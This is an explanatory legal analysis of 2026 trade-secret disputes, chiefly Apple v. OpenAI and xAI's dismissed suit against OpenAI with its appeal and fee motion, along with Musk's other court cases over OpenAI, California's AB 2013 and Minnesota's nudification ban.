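The emails concern a warning that Apple said it had sent in February and that OpenAI had ignored. On 23 February Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. Minutes later Gross mistakenly sent Chang an email meant for a former Apple employee named Wang, thanking him for a phone call that Chang and Gross had never had. That evening Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers, accusing Gross of lying about the call and asking whether he really represented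 Apple. Gross apologized, Apple briefly confirmed that he did, and the correspondence stopped until Apple sued.

This undermines Apple's claim that OpenAI never responded, but OpenAI also overstates what the emails show. OpenAI says Apple told it that it was "resolving any issues", but Gross used those words in the email to describe Wang's offer to cooperate with Apple, not relations between the two companies. By Gross's account, only the second email went to the wrong person. Chang did receive the first.

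That could affect what OpenAI had reason to know, depending on what was in the attached letter. OpenAI says Apple never raised the specific allegations in the lawsuit, and Chang would not have learned much about Liu or Tan from a complaint about Wang.

The text messages help OpenAI more. They show a former colleague at Apple asking Liu technical questions on 27 January, 14 February and 5 March, all after he had left. In March, Liu directed the employee to a folder in the team's shared storage and named people to contact. Somebody else on the thread called this "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. The colleague's requests give Liu an innocent reason for some of his contact with Apple.

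The published messages include no request that would account for dozens of downloads, and they do not address what Liu allegedly wrote to Peng. OpenAI says former employees commonly keep access because Apple fails to shut it off. Still having access does not give them permission to use it, but such a failure may help OpenAI by casting doubt on whether Apple took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

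OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. Apple says it has seen no sign of such precautions in the interviews. Both accounts could be true if Tan instructed his staff but not the candidates.

OpenAI also contends that Apple is suing to slow down a competitor and discourage its own employees from leaving, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026). Apple may well want both, but that would not give OpenAI a defence if Apple's evidence is good.

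### Early access to OpenAI's records

Before it asked for an injunction, Apple offered OpenAI a way to avoid one. 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* lists its five demands:

1. Neither open nor use Apple's confidential information.
2. End any use or sharing of it that is already under way.
3. Keep everything that could be evidence.
4. Let forensic experts examine devices, email, cloud storage and work chats.
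5. Search OpenAI's own systems for Apple's information.

OpenAI accepted the first three and refused the other two. On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction and, in a separate motion, for early discovery. It also says it has reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes Apple calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

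The case is assigned to Judge Edward Davila, who also handled *WeRide* and *Autodesk*. In *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (Davila, 2023), he dismissed part of Apple's case against a chip start-up that had recruited Apple engineers and allowed the rest to continue.

On 13 October Davila granted part of the request for early discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) gives the terms. The defendants had 14 days to hand over most of the material, and five for anything they had already collected. Apple would get:

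- forensic copies of devices that the defendants had already made
- guides, scripts, checklists and presentations used in interviewing Apple candidates for OpenAI's hardware group
- Liu's conversations with Peng since January on LINE, the messaging app to which he had allegedly told her to switch
- sworn testimony from Liu, Tan and Peng, and from representatives of the companies

He refused to order early production of all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, leaving that for ordinary discovery. He also postponed several requests that used the term "Apple Originated Information" until Apple could define it better, because he found the term "amorphous".

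OpenAI had argued that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. Davila thought the objection was "not entirely frivolous" for some of the requests, but Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of its trade secrets, which made it harder for Apple to claim that whatever it found in the files was a trade secret.

Davila was also concerned that evidence could be lost. Apple's expert had concluded that Liu used one of Apple's trade-secret files in March 2026. Apple also said that in June, Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then start using them, which could overwrite traces of earlier activity. The defendants answered that Apple did not claim either of them had deleted or restored anything. Their expert found no evidence that Liu had used a trade-secret file with an AI platform, which is narrower than a finding that he never used one. Davila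 did not choose between the experts, but he considered the risk to logs and similar records real enough to justify acting early.

Apple won this access while OpenAI's request to dismiss the whole suit was still pending. xAI had asked for six months to look for evidence and was given no time, partly because it was still looking for a basis for its claim, whereas Apple could point Davila to specific conversations on a named app between two named people.

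At the end of October, Davila ordered OpenAI to provide more information about its employees' use of devices and tools and about its recruiting, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

### Did Apple get an injunction?

Davila had not ruled on Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, but at a hearing on 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to grant one, which headlines treated as a victory for Apple. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, so the remark suggests he thought at least part of Apple's case was strong.

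He was less comfortable with Apple's plan to inspect every device and storage system that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that the inspections would cover only a small number of employees. He said OpenAI had "a few bad apples" and knew who they were.

The next day the two sides signed an agreement, which Davila approved on 16 October. According to the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information and not to destroy evidence. They also agreed to let Apple's expert inspect forensic copies of employees' devices and accounts that held Apple information. Davila then declared the injunction request moot, meaning he no longer needed to decide it.

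OpenAI had accepted the ban on use and the duty to preserve evidence in August, so Apple's main gain was the inspection, which was narrower than it had originally demanded. OpenAI agreed to copy the devices of 14 employees, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The terms do not appear to include a general search of OpenAI's systems, the last of Apple's five demands.

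Because Davila made the agreement a court order, OpenAI could face penalties for breaking it. OpenAI did not admit having any of Apple's secrets. It says it neither has nor wants them, so promising not to use them should restrict it little. Lowenstein Sandler had warned that an injunction could materially delay OpenAI's hardware, but the agreement would do so only if OpenAI's designs depend on Apple's information.

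So far Davila has ruled on what Apple may see and how quickly, but not on whether anyone took a trade secret. Apple and OpenAI will not face each other over the main claims until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

Apple has meanwhile made its claims more specific. Its complaint described five broad categories of secrets, including how all its suppliers and internal teams fit together. By 1 December, it was alleging the theft of 481 trade secrets (Dent, 2026, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*). A long list gives Apple more chances to succeed on at least one item, but Apple has to define each item properly, which 3D Systems failed to do with a list of 12.

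### The motion to dismiss and the xAI ruling

OpenAI asked Davila in August to dismiss the case. It argued that Apple had not investigated adequately before suing and had not shown that it owned a protectable trade secret, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss lawsuit*. It also offered an innocent explanation for Tan's conduct that it called "at least equally plausible".

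Apple used that phrase in its response, arguing that Ninth Circuit precedent lets a case go forward when two plausible explanations compete (MacRumors, 2026). *Starr v. Baca* (2011) is good authority for this, but the same court was stricter two years later in *Century Aluminum*. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and which one a judge emphasizes can decide a close case. Apple is in a stronger position than xAI under either decision, because the code-name question and the alleged downloads tend to rule out an innocent explanation.

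Apple also objected that OpenAI was relying on material Davila could not consider yet: text messages, OpenAI's own interview guide and a website listing Apple's code names. OpenAI presumably included the website to show that the names were no longer secret. The website might explain how an interviewer knew a code name, but not why he asked for the plan behind it.

Apple responded to the demand for more detail about its secrets by citing a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling and arguing that a detailed public description would reveal them, Cult of Mac reports. The ruling appears to be the one that leaves the question of how much detail is required until later in a DTSA case, and it counters one of OpenAI's main arguments here.

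The motion was still pending in mid-October, and reports of the case up to the start of December mention no ruling on it. But the motion no longer seems to be delaying the case. Davila has set a schedule, and OpenAI has filed counterclaims, which defendants usually include with their answer to a complaint rather than file while a motion to dismiss is pending. OpenAI may have lost the motion, in whole or in part, or withdrawn it.

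It is also unclear whether the xAI ruling played any part. Accounts of OpenAI's motion, Apple's response and Davila's October orders do not mention it. It would be surprising if OpenAI's lawyers had ignored a ruling their client had won in the same district two months earlier, and their objection that Apple was recasting "ordinary job interviews" as theft is close to the argument Lin accepted. Davila does not have to follow Lin's ruling, because one district judge's decision does not bind another.

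### The three cases compared

The entries below on requests, receipt and use are allegations, except where they give a defendant's answer.

| | xAI v. OpenAI | Scale AI v. Mercor | Apple v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for what | OpenAI's interviewers asked Li about his past work | No specific request reported; Mercor's chief executive was in contact with Ling before he moved files | Tan and other interviewers asked for parts, prototypes, design files and the plan for an unannounced product |
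| Evidence of receipt | A slide deck Li had made, which xAI could not show he had presented | More than 100 documents in Ling's personal drive; Mercor says it never opened them | Messages about interviews, and files Liu downloaded while employed by OpenAI |
| Evidence of use | No supporting facts | An approach to a Scale customer | Metal finishing by a supplier, and an expert's conclusion that Liu used one file |
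| Stage reached | Ended before discovery | Complaint filed; later progress unclear | Discovery under way |
| Result | Dismissed with prejudice | No confirmed ruling | Agreed order on use and inspection; no decision on liability |

xAI lost because it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI "knowingly obtained or used" its information, in the summary that accompanies Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Apple has something to offer on each part of that phrase. It says a senior officer asked for secrets he would have recognised, that an OpenAI employee downloaded files, and that a supplier applied a secret process for OpenAI's benefit. Scale's case, as far as its allegations are known, falls somewhere between the two.

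Apple's complaint is stronger largely because people discussed OpenAI's interviews on devices that Apple could search, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI behaved better towards xAI than towards Apple. xAI's engineers used Signal to talk to OpenAI's recruiter, and xAI knew about only some of those messages. If Peng and the other candidates had kept everything on a private app from the beginning, Apple might also have had little more than a group of departures and some suspicious downloads.

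Apple makes the devices and runs the accounts that its employees use both at home and at work, which gives it an advantage few other plaintiffs could match. This is one of OpenAI's grievances.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 14 October, hours before the injunction hearing, OpenAI told Davila that Apple might have OpenAI's secrets. It described a man who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and then went back. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), OpenAI accused him of sending more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files allegedly included detailed images, engineering and manufacturing data, and reports on coating and sealing the components. He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day at OpenAI.

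OpenAI said it had discovered this through the forensic investigation that Apple's lawsuit prompted. Apple replied the same day that it had been unable to find any OpenAI information as of 12 October, and complained that OpenAI had filed without notice.

On 27 November OpenAI made the accusation in formal counterclaims, which cover more than the files. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), published in The Straits Times, OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working on OpenAI's devices, and of encouraging employees to work on personal Apple devices and accounts that they cannot easily separate from their jobs when they leave. OpenAI says Apple then keeps access to those accounts and uses it to "monitor and ensnare departing employees". OpenAI and the two engineers have separately argued that Apple's lawsuit depended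 on reading Liu's personal messages without authorisation after he left.

Apple denies using the returning employee to get OpenAI's information or trying to suppress competition. It called the counterclaims a "transparent attempt to distract" from Apple's own suit. The timing of the October filing looks tactical, but that has no bearing on whether the employee took the files.

The counterclaims put OpenAI in xAI's old position. It alleges that an employee took files on his way out, and it must now connect them to the company that hired him. OpenAI suspects that stealing the documents may have been "his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". Even if that is true, it would show only his own intentions. To show inducement, OpenAI would need evidence that somebody at Apple sent him or asked him to bring something back.

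OpenAI makes one allegation that resembles xAI's account of Li's interview. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI says the man presented its product plans to senior Apple executives after he returned. He was an Apple employee by then, not a candidate, so Apple could be vicariously liable if he disclosed secrets as part of his job. But Lin's June ruling complicates a claim based on the executives' own conduct. If hearing a secret is only "passive receipt", OpenAI must show that the executives asked for the presentation knowing what would be in it, or that Apple used what they learned.

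## The appeal and OpenAI's claim for legal fees

Lin's June order ended xAI's trade-secret claim in her court. On 13 July 2026 xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and within hours OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. The appeal matters more to other companies because an appeals court, unlike Lin, can make rules that other judges have to follow.

### What the dismissal binds

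Because Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, the usual federal rules on final judgments also bar xAI from suing OpenAI over the events of summer 2025 on legal theories it could have raised but didn't. The judgment remains in effect while the appeal is pending.

xAI has a few ways around it. If OpenAI started training models with xAI's code in 2027, xAI could try to sue over that, although OpenAI would call it a continuation of the old claim. xAI can also ask Lin to reopen the case because of new evidence, if it asks within a year of the judgment and could not reasonably have found the evidence sooner. Its suit against Li might produce some, and the June order does not affect that suit, since Li was not a party to the OpenAI case.

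The order does not bind other courts, though they may follow it if they find its reasoning persuasive. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind judges in other districts, judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case.

Her reasoning on inducement will probably persuade more judges than her reasoning on acquisition, because it applies familiar rules about plausibility and is consistent with earlier cases from the same district. Her view that passively receiving a secret is not acquiring it relies on remarks in *Silvaco* that other courts need not follow.

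### xAI's appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The appeal is separate from Musk's own appeal in his suit against OpenAI.

In its opening brief, filed in August, xAI argued that Lin had misapplied the DTSA and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees. It said her decision set "an impossibly high bar" for complaints and gave bad actors a "roadmap" for avoiding liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

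The roadmap argument is a good one against the passive-receipt rule. If the rule covers interviewers who recognise a rival's secret, a careful company could obtain secrets by asking open questions, letting candidates talk and making sure nobody wrote down a request. The argument is weaker on inducement, because xAI's facts were consistent with ordinary hiring. "Impossibly high" is also an exaggeration, because Flexport got a trade-secret claim past the same judge in 2025.

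Under the standard federal timetable, OpenAI's answering brief was due 30 days after xAI's brief, and xAI then had 21 days to file an optional reply. The Ninth Circuit readily extends these deadlines by a month. Outside groups had a week after xAI filed to submit friend-of-the-court briefs supporting it. Public reports up to early December mention no such brief, no answer from OpenAI and no date for argument. Civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit often take well over a year, so a decision may not come before late 2027.

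The three judges who hear the appeal will review the dismissal without deferring to Lin and will apply the plausibility standard to the March complaint themselves. This helps xAI, particularly because the Ninth Circuit's decisions on competing explanations, *Starr* and *Century Aluminum*, support different outcomes.

The judges will defer more to Lin's refusal to allow another complaint. They ask whether she abused her discretion, which is especially broad when a plaintiff has already had a chance to fix its complaint. She still needed a valid reason, and if hers was that any amendment would be futile, the judges can decide for themselves whether new facts might have saved the claim. But xAI would have to identify those facts. It had asked Lin to give it six months, hoping the Li case would produce some, which suggests it had none in June.

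Most Ninth Circuit decisions are unpublished, so later courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. A published opinion binds every federal trial court in California and eight other western states. That includes Davila's court, where Apple is suing OpenAI.

| Possible decision | Effect on this case | Effect on later suits |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal stands because xAI's facts did not support its inferences | xAI has lost, unless the Supreme Court steps in | Little new law, though plaintiffs would have more reason to look for facts about the hiring company before suing |
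| The dismissal stands because passive receipt is not acquisition | The same | If published, plaintiffs throughout the region must show that the company sought, used or disclosed the secret |
| Lin should have allowed another amendment | xAI files a fourth version of its complaint | Small, and mostly about how many attempts a plaintiff gets |
| The complaint was good enough | xAI gets discovery, and OpenAI can still win later | If published, a suspicious interview and a copied codebase might be enough to reach a rival's records |

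The first result seems most likely. If the judges agree that xAI's facts don't support an inference that Li disclosed any secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers recognised them, they can stop there without deciding whether listening to a secret counts as acquiring it, which is the part of Lin's order that other companies would most like settled.

### When a losing plaintiff has to pay

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The DTSA makes an exception in 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(D). If a plaintiff makes a misappropriation claim "in bad faith", which circumstantial evidence can establish, the court may award reasonable attorney's fees to the winner. A winning plaintiff can also recover fees under this clause if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

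Congress did not define bad faith. California courts had already developed a two-part test for a similar state law, and the Ninth Circuit (2016) described it as requiring both "objective speciousness" and "subjective bad faith". A claim is objectively specious if it has no reasonable basis in fact or law. Subjective bad faith means the plaintiff sued, or continued the suit, for an improper reason such as harassing a competitor.

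Courts elsewhere phrase the test for bad faith differently, and *OpenAI Fires Back* (Tishler, 2025) compares several versions. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, does not find bad faith if a claim had "at least some chance of success". The Third Circuit asks whether the plaintiff had no evidence at all and either knew its claim lacked merit or was reckless about it. The Seventh Circuit is more favorable to defendants and may find bad faith when either the claim is frivolous or the plaintiff had an improper purpose.

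Lin's district has awarded fees under the two-part test before. In 2018 Swarmify failed to get a preliminary injunction in its suit against Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm. The judge criticised Swarmify's "elusive moving targets", meaning that its account of its secrets kept changing. Swarmify dropped the case four months later. Holland & Knight's *Trade Secret Defendant Awarded Fees for “Objectively Specious” DTSA Claims* (2018) describes the award that followed. Cloudflare asked only for the $199,599.71 it had spent after the injunction ruling, arguing that Swarmify must have known by then that its case was hopeless. The court granted part of the request, according to *Swarmify v. Cloudflare Order Granting in Part Motion for Attorneys Fees* (2018).

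The most relevant appeal is *RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry*, from 2019. RJB sued a former sales representative over a customer list and a company phone containing customers' contact details, and lost because it could not prove damages. The trial judge also ordered RJB to pay $293,711 in fees, finding that its claims were "objectively specious" and that it had kept pursuing them for the improper purpose of preventing competition, according to Mealey's *Attorney Fees, Costs Awarded to Defendant in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2018).

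The Ninth Circuit agreed that RJB should lose but reversed the fee award. According to Gibbons Law Alert's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Fee Award in DTSA Case*, the judges looked at the question afresh and found nothing to support a finding of bad faith. Tishler takes the case to mean that even a meritless claim does not justify fees without evidence of an improper motive or intentional abuse of the court process.

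The Ninth Circuit's *Rjb Wholesale, Inc. v. Jeffrey Castleberry* (2019) is awkward for OpenAI because the trial judge there found a motive very similar to the one OpenAI alleges. But the decision is marked as non-precedential, so it does not bind Lin, who could read it narrowly.

### Did xAI sue in bad faith?

OpenAI prepared this argument from the start. In the last of the fourteen defences in its October 2025 answer, it called xAI's claims frivolous and in bad faith and cited the fee provision. OpenAI said then that Musk was suing to distract from the failures of his own AI company. In the July motion, it argued that xAI wanted to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Both motives could be true, but the second helps OpenAI more because suing to frighten engineers is a clearer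 misuse of the courts than suing to embarrass a competitor.

The complaint gives this argument some support. xAI described former employees whom it did not accuse of misappropriating anything, and OpenAI asked Lin in October 2025 to strike those passages as "immaterial" and "scandalous". An engineer thinking of leaving xAI might reasonably have worried about appearing in the next complaint. But xAI was trying to show a pattern of recruitment, so it had to include people who look innocent individually.

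The recruiter's link may be OpenAI's best evidence. If xAI could read Li's email and knew that the link led to hiring paperwork, as OpenAI says, then xAI based its most suspicious allegation on something it knew was misleading. That would be evidence of dishonesty, which a weak claim alone is not. To decide this, Lin would need to examine what xAI's lawyers knew before they filed.

OpenAI can also point to Lin's remark that xAI should have investigated first, and to its own unanswered offers to check whether any xAI material had reached it. These suggest that xAI was careless or rushed, but do not necessarily show an improper motive.

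xAI's response to the motion has not appeared in public reports, but it has good material for one. Lin accepted in February that employees had taken confidential information, and she had already granted an order against Li. She also let xAI amend its complaint, which a judge would be less likely to do for a claim she thought could never succeed. And xAI told her openly in February that it expected proof of OpenAI's role to come from discovery. A company can honestly believe in a case that it cannot yet support.

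Courts have often refused fees in similar circumstances. Tishler describes *Design Gaps v. Hall* (2024), in which a federal court in North Carolina dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had not identified a trade secret. The court then held that "transparently flawed" pleadings did not prove dishonest intent. In *TransPerfect v. Lionbridge* (2022), a New York court refused fees even though the plaintiff's claims turned out to lack supporting evidence. *Court Denies Request for Attorneys' Fees Against Counterclaimant with Ill-Defined Trade Secret* (Goracke, 2023) covers a southern California case in which the judge called the claims "objectively specious" but "subjectively honest" and awarded no fees.

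California's state courts have been tougher. In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), an appeals court upheld an order for the plaintiffs to pay $1,352,000 in fees because they had sued in bad faith on a theory of inevitable disclosure. OpenAI also described xAI's theory as inevitable disclosure, so *FLIR* is an obvious case for it to cite, but xAI's March complaint alleged past conduct rather than a future risk.

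State judges can also infer the motive for a suit from the weakness of the claim. California Attorney's Fees' *Trade Secret Misappropriation* describes a case in which a court upheld an award of about $1.1 million after a jury quickly rejected flimsy evidence and the plaintiff offered no direct evidence of its good faith. xAI would be wise to give Lin a sworn account of what it knew and why it sued.

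OpenAI's request for the whole sum will probably fail. A partial award, as in *Swarmify*, is more realistic. Lin could decide that xAI filed its first two complaints in good faith but should have dropped the case after February, when she told it what was missing. Even this would be a little harsh, since xAI amended with her permission and added new allegations about the interview.

There is no report that Lin has ruled on the motion. She may decide it while the appeal continues or wait for the outcome. Waiting would make sense because only the winning side can collect fees. If the Ninth Circuit revives the case, OpenAI will no longer be the winner, and any fee award would be overturned along with the dismissal.

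Whoever loses the fee motion can appeal that ruling too. In *Gorovenko v. Activate Clean Energy LLC*, a 2025 appeal over DTSA fees, the Ninth Circuit said it reviews a decision to award or deny fees for abuse of discretion. If Lin applies the right test and denies fees, OpenAI will have trouble getting the decision reversed.

### Which lawsuits would a fee award discourage?

A company that sues mainly to slow down a rival or frighten its own staff gets much of what it wants on the day it files, because the publicity is immediate and a dismissal nine months later does not undo it. The risk of having to pay the other side's legal fees makes this tactic more expensive and gives the plaintiff a reason to drop a hopeless claim early, since the fees grow with every motion.

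But a judge who has just dismissed a complaint cannot easily tell a dishonest suit from an honest one filed too early. Suppose two AI companies each lose an engineer who copied code before joining a competitor. The first company sues because it believes the competitor has the code. The second doubts that, and sues to discourage its other engineers from leaving. Before discovery, both can describe the copying in detail but not what the competitor did with the files, so their complaints may be almost identical.

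The separate requirement of an improper motive protects a plaintiff that sues honestly. It offers less protection when judges infer the motive from a lack of evidence, because an honest plaintiff in an AI case may have very little. A sensible compromise would be for judges to look for signs that the plaintiff knew its claim was unfounded, such as an allegation its own records contradicted, or a refusal to look at evidence the other side offered before the suit.

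The effect of a fee award also depends on the plaintiff's size. A bill of just over $1 million would be a minor expense for xAI. A court's finding of bad faith would probably hurt the company more, because other defendants could cite it. The risk of the same bill might deter a start-up with a year's cash from suing, even if its code really is on a competitor's server.

Tishler wrote in 2025 that a win for OpenAI could discourage companies from using trade-secret suits as a competitive weapon. A fee award from Lin would not bind other judges, but lawyers who advise on such suits would certainly notice it. The award might also work against OpenAI, because Apple can ask for its own fees if OpenAI's trade-secret accusation against it fails for lack of evidence about what Apple did.

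## Musk's other court cases in 2026

A jury rejected Musk's suit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission on 18 May 2026, and Lin dismissed xAI's claim for good on 15 June. Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, called the dismissal Musk's "second legal loss against OpenAI in four weeks". The Next Web wrote that his legal campaign against the company had "produced nothing but defeats". A third case, an antitrust suit that Musk's companies brought against OpenAI in Texas, was still pending in the autumn.

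### The verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and left in 2018. In his suit he accused the company and Altman of "stealing a charity", meaning that they had betrayed its original mission in order to enrich themselves. Reuters put the claim at $150 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) says he sought hundreds of billions and sweeping changes to OpenAI's governance.

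A federal jury in Oakland heard the case under another judge in Lin's district. After an 11-day trial, the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

A statute of limitations gives a person a fixed number of years to sue, usually counted from when they discovered the harm or should have. If jurors find that the deadline has passed, they don't need to decide whether the defendant did anything wrong. The verdict left Altman in charge and OpenAI's corporate structure intact, but it did not clear the company of betraying its mission. The trial also made embarrassing documents public, including, according to The Next Web, the journals of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, which described the nonprofit mission as "a lie".

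Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, but reports up to early December do not describe the appeal's progress. He will probably find it hard to overturn the jury's finding about when he knew enough to sue, because appeals courts defer heavily to juries on facts. An error in the judge's instructions to the jury about the deadline for suing would give him a better chance.

### California's training-data law

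xAI's suit against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has more to do with the OpenAI case because it turned partly on trade secrets. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained it on. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. A summary has to cover 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, how many data points they contain and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might tell her a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

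xAI asked a federal court in southern California to block the law while it challenged it. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

xAI argued that requiring it to publish its trade secrets would take its property without payment, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, because a trade secret loses its protection once published. Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets. But xAI had described its own in terms too "generalized, abstract" to show that it would probably win, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

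xAI had nearly the opposite problem before Lin in its case against OpenAI, where it had described what it considered secret but lacked facts about what OpenAI had done. Nobody disputes what California has done, because the statute is public, so xAI needed to identify a real secret that a summary would reveal. That is awkward to do in a public filing, though judges often let companies file sensitive details under seal.

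xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets a milder test, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point but not a likelihood. He thought the evidence was too thin to say whether the law was unconstitutionally vague.

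The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. In its July brief, California argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not named a specific secret it would have to publish. It also said the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public (quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A week later, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting California, summarised on its page *xAI v. Bonta*. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give consumers accurate facts about a product, and that this law does not appear to burden xAI unduly. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

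At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Judges often put their hardest questions to the side they end up agreeing with, so her question is weak evidence that she favors xAI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to disclose remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court.

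xAI has in fact posted a summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. It is hard to see a competitor learning much from that. xAI's better argument is that the statute does not say how much more detail California could demand.

Winning this appeal would do little to help xAI's case against OpenAI, because Lin's dismissal of that case did not depend on whether xAI's information was secret.

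### A win in Minnesota and other rulings

xAI has done better against a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photo does not show. The governor signed it in May, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect, claiming that it restricts free speech.

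Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He thought xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and its neighbours, put Minnesota's ban on "nudified" images on hold while xAI appeals. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against such images. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so it is unclear which argument persuaded the judges.

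The outcome of the Texas antitrust suit is less clear. X Corp., which runs Musk's social network, and SpaceXAI, as the AI business is now called, sued over Apple building ChatGPT into its devices. They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. On 14 September, Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the claims against Apple with prejudice at the companies' request, because they had settled, and left the claims against OpenAI in place. The filing did not disclose the settlement terms (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*), so this could be a good deal for Musk or a retreat.

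OpenAI asked to see the settlement agreement between SpaceXAI and Apple. Apple was also suing OpenAI by then, so OpenAI had reason to want to know what its two opponents had agreed to. The court refused because the settlement was not relevant to the claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

Musk's most expensive loss may be in a suit brought by Twitter investors. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that he had defrauded them with two posts in May 2022, during his $44 billion takeover of the company. The posts were about the deal and the number of spam bots on Twitter. Investors say the damages could reach $2.6 billion. On 6 July Judge Charles Breyer upheld most of the verdict, siding with Musk only on a narrow point about the later post, and granted the investors interest for the period before judgment. *Judge upholds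 Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict* (Stan, 2026) quotes his ruling: "Buyer's remorse is not an exception to the securities laws." Musk has appealed, according to Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*.

Two smaller cases are pending. X Corp. wants the Ninth Circuit to revive its claims against two nonprofits that scraped posts to study online hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges were sceptical at a hearing, and that one doubted the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. In Texas, xAI is suing Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. The company says she broke its terms of service by suing it in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

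| Case and court | Claim | Ground of decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter investors v. Musk, San Francisco | Securities fraud | Jury found two posts false or misleading | Verdict mostly upheld; Musk has appealed |
| xAI v. Bonta, southern California | Disclosure law is unconstitutional | xAI not likely enough to win; secrets described too abstractly | Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in November |
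| Musk v. OpenAI, Oakland | Betrayal of nonprofit mission | Sued too late | Musk's lawyers said they would appeal |
| xAI v. OpenAI, San Francisco | Trade-secret misappropriation | Too few facts about OpenAI's conduct | On appeal; fee motion pending |
| xAI v. Ellison, Minnesota | Nudification ban restricts free speech | Trial judge: delay and no irreparable harm; Eighth Circuit: no reasons given | Ban on hold during the appeal |
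| X Corp. and SpaceXAI v. Apple and OpenAI, Texas | Antitrust conspiracy | None; settled with Apple | Claims against OpenAI continue |
| X Corp. v. two nonprofits, Ninth Circuit | Scraping of posts | No appeal ruling reported | Pending |
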